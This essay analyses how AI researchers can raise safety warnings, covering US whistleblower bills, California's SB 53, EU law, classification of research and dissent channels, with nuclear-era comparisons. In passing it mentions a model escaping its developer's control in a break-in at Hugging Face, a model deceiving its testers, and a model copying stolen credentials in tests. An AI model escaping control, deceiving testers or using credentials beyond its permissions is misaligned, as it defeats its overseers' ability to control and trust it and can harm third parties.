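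A professional society can lend its authority to a warning, but it may be too slow for AI. The American Physical Society published its study of laser weapons four years after Reagan announced his missile shield. AI companies release new models every few months, so a society would have to publish much faster or study questions that do not depend on one model.

Independent measurement produced some of the best evidence in the earlier disputes, because St. Louis families could give away baby teeth without anyone's permission, whereas outside AI testers usually need the company's. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that a company can suspend the account of a tester who finds something inconvenient. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety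 auditors by 31 December 2026. Auditors should see much more than outside testers, but a company that hires its own auditor can replace it, which is a form of sponsor dependence.

A collective statement protects its signers only if their employer tolerates it. The AI companies endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", but the Environmental Protection Agency suspended about 140 of the employees who signed a declaration of dissent.

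Resignation is good evidence of sincerity, particularly when the person gives up as much as Coxon did. It proves little about the danger unless the person can also produce documents, as Piltz did with the edited climate reports. But an AI researcher who took confidential files could face a lawsuit.

The order of these routes matters. A dated, written complaint inside the company makes it easier to prove later that the company knew of the problem and that any punishment followed the complaint. It also gives a well-meaning manager a chance to act. Someone who resigns first gives up most of these advantages.

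### What American law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Federal protection for private employees mostly depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report, and most states protect only people who report illegal conduct. A researcher who thinks a legal experiment is dangerous may therefore have no protection.

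In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to close this gap. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and contractors who reported any of three things:

- a breach of federal law in the development or use of AI;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

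Researchers could take safety concerns to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or a manager with the power to act. An employee who proved retaliation would get their job back, twice their lost pay, and damages. No contract could waive these rights.

The Senate sent the bill to its committee on health, education and labour. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

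The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broader draft from the same month, offers less certain protection. Its definition of a reportable violation covers only breaches of federal law. It covers dangers that break no law through a cross-reference to the rules for civil servants, and courts would have to decide how those rules apply to a private company. The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which could override part of California's law. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would override stronger state laws.

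Supporters of Grassley's bill have found several weaknesses in it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) objects to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" because an employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite any token measure as its response. It is reasonable to want companies to have a chance to fix a problem first, but a researcher who sees only one part of a project may have no way of knowing what managers did about a report.

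The bill also leaves out many of the people best placed to notice a problem. Outside evaluators work for separate organisations, and often the AI company pays neither the evaluators nor their employers. Gitau and colleagues cite a precedent from finance, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the complainant worked for a subsidiary. Congress later had to amend the law.

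The bill also does not mention immigration status or equity, both of which give employers power over their staff. A foreign researcher who loses a job may also have to leave the country. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in equity at risk when he refused OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, and a court might consider the value of equity in a private company too speculative to compensate.

Sayidali and colleagues also think the protection comes too late. The bill would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but would not penalise the company for imposing the agreement. Employees who do not know the agreement is unenforceable may stay silent anyway. In finance, an SEC rule makes the attempt to silence someone a violation in itself, and one case led to an $18 million penalty.

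Even a good law would leave the facts of many cases in dispute. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Under Grassley's bill, she would have to show only that her warning contributed to the dismissal. That is easier than proving it was the main reason, but she would still need evidence of what her managers were thinking.

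Finally, the bill does not protect people who go to the press or the public, so it would not have covered Coxon's post on X. Gitau and colleagues want to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. This condition seems better than protecting all public disclosure or none, because companies have legitimate secrets, including details that would help someone steal or misuse a model.

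When Anthropic went public in November, its employees gained protection under Sarbanes-Oxley for reporting that the company had defrauded shareholders, which might include misleading investors about the safety of its models. The law would not help an employee whose company had described the danger accurately and continued its work anyway.

### California and the European Union

California went further than Congress in September 2025 with a law called SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of a frontier developer may report a breach of the law, including a false statement by the company about its safety practices. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on the company's response, and brief the board every quarter. These deadlines make it harder for a manager to ignore a warning.

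The protection is much narrower when no law has been broken, covering only employees whose job involves assessing or handling serious safety incidents, and not contractors. The danger must be a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few specified ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

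If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the July break-in at Hugging Face and warned the state, the warning would probably not have qualified. The model did escape control, but the employee could hardly have predicted damage on the scale required.

SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activities of the federal government. This matters for anyone who objects to a military use of AI, as Google employees did over Project Maven. Whistleblower laws seldom protect such dissent from policy. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments made fewer people eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages.

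The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects a wider group, including contractors, volunteers and whistleblowers' relatives who might face retaliation. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have not acted in time or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of the Act. But the directive concerns breaches of EU law, so it is less useful to someone reporting a danger that involves no such breach. It also leaves national secrecy rules in place, and most frontier AI researchers work outside the EU.

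### If the work becomes secret

All these protections would help researchers less if the government classified AI research. The National Security Agency is already considering clearances for people who do sensitive code-breaking work with AI, and a wider scheme could follow the model of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

The courts might limit such a scheme. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), by two researchers who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, argues that a ban on publishing AI research would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens. American courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional, and to justify one the government has to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It could perhaps do this for a working attack on encryption. To classify AI research more generally, it might have to convince a judge that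 AI could escape human control, which is much of what the dissenting researchers have been saying. Mark and Scher also think Congress would have to pass a new law.

These limits mostly help people outside the secret work. Someone who accepts a clearance signs an agreement to keep secrets and has very little protection against losing the clearance. The main precedent is the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and a past drinking problem. The Court ruled that the board that hears federal employment disputes could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. It held that predicting who will keep a secret is a judgement for the executive branch.

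Judges have since refused to review many claims that a clearance decision was retaliatory or discriminatory, although they may still hear some constitutional claims. Congress has banned officials from withdrawing a clearance to punish a protected disclosure, but complaints go to reviewers inside the executive branch. If a researcher at an AI company lost a clearance for criticising a programme, the company could truthfully say it had to remove them from the work. Grassley's bill would then be of little use, because a court could not examine the official's real reason for withdrawing the clearance.

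Going public would also be more dangerous. Disclosing classified defence information can be a crime under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. The two people in Beri and Baker's sample who lost their anonymity, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, had both leaked classified documents and went to prison. A researcher with a clearance could lawfully take a warning to an inspector general or certain members of Congress, but colleagues outside the secret work could not check it, as happened with the X-ray laser.

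### Dissent inside a state-run project

The government might go further and take over the development of the most advanced AI, as a congressional advisory commission proposed in 2024. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how such a project could be made safer, without arguing for or against it. She interviewed experts and borrowed ideas from existing institutions.

For disagreements, she proposes a channel like the nuclear regulator's, whose reviewers must resolve the issue as well as pass it on. A surrogate could present the case to keep the author anonymous. For emergencies, she suggests copying a system that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials at the same time. In its first year, around 1960, that system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Under such a system, an official like Harrison in 1945 could not have put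 a warning in a file while the president was abroad.

Her boldest proposal is to let any member of the technical staff stop a training run. Toyota lets any worker on a production line do something similar by pulling a cord. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. At each stage of a model's development, the staff would have to make a documented case that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve.

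Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the power to stop a run. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour would limit the damage, but it would also make the power less useful, because those deciding whether to extend the pause might be the people most committed to finishing first.

The board is therefore the most important part of the plan. If its members owed their positions to the project's leaders, the channel would be as closed as the one through Compton. Authority from Congress would make them more independent, but the president would probably still control their clearances. It is unclear whether existing whistleblower law covers people who use official dissent channels. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress state that it does, and protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

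These procedures would work best for technical warnings, such as evidence that a model was deceiving its testers, and less well for objections to a project's purpose. A review panel would probably not have changed what the Interim Committee wanted the bomb for. But a board with the power to withhold approval could at least force a project's leaders to answer such an objection before continuing.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

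AI differs from the nuclear cases, which make up much of the record, in ways that change the advice. Most AI researchers work for private companies, so they can change employers more easily than a physicist at Los Alamos could, but they have less protection in other ways. A company can dismiss someone without the hearing that Oppenheimer had, and no freedom of information law requires it to release its files decades later, so its record of a dispute like the one over the Szilard petition may never become public.

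Shares also give companies a hold over their staff. Sayidali and colleagues note that employees of private AI companies can often sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so an employee may be rich on paper but still need the employer's goodwill. A stock market listing weakens this hold by giving employees another way to sell. But it doesn't help employees whose shares have not vested, and it gives everyone who owns shares a reason to avoid alarming investors.

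The number of competitors matters too. The United States had one serious rival for the hydrogen bomb, and the president alone could decide whether to build it. Several American and Chinese companies are now building frontier AI, so a researcher who persuades one company to stop may only shift the work to another.

Secrecy may not give a leading country much time for caution either. Hatz cites Toby Ord's conclusion from the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even under security as strict as at Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have little time for safety research at the end. If Ord is right, researchers who wait until their company is ahead to raise a safety problem may find that nobody has time to deal with it.

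The biggest difference is that the harm from AI is less certain. After July 1945 nobody could doubt that an atomic bomb would destroy a city, and scientists and officials argued mainly about what to do with it. AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will escape human control at all. Many of their warnings are therefore partly dissent from policy and partly claims about an unsettled scientific question. This uncertainty makes officials' doubts more reasonable than they would have been about the bomb, and makes it harder for a researcher to prove the "substantial and specific danger" that Grassley's bill requires.

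A researcher can partly overcome this by warning about something others can check. For example, a regulator, a rival laboratory or a judge could investigate the claim that a model copied stolen credentials in four of fifty tests.
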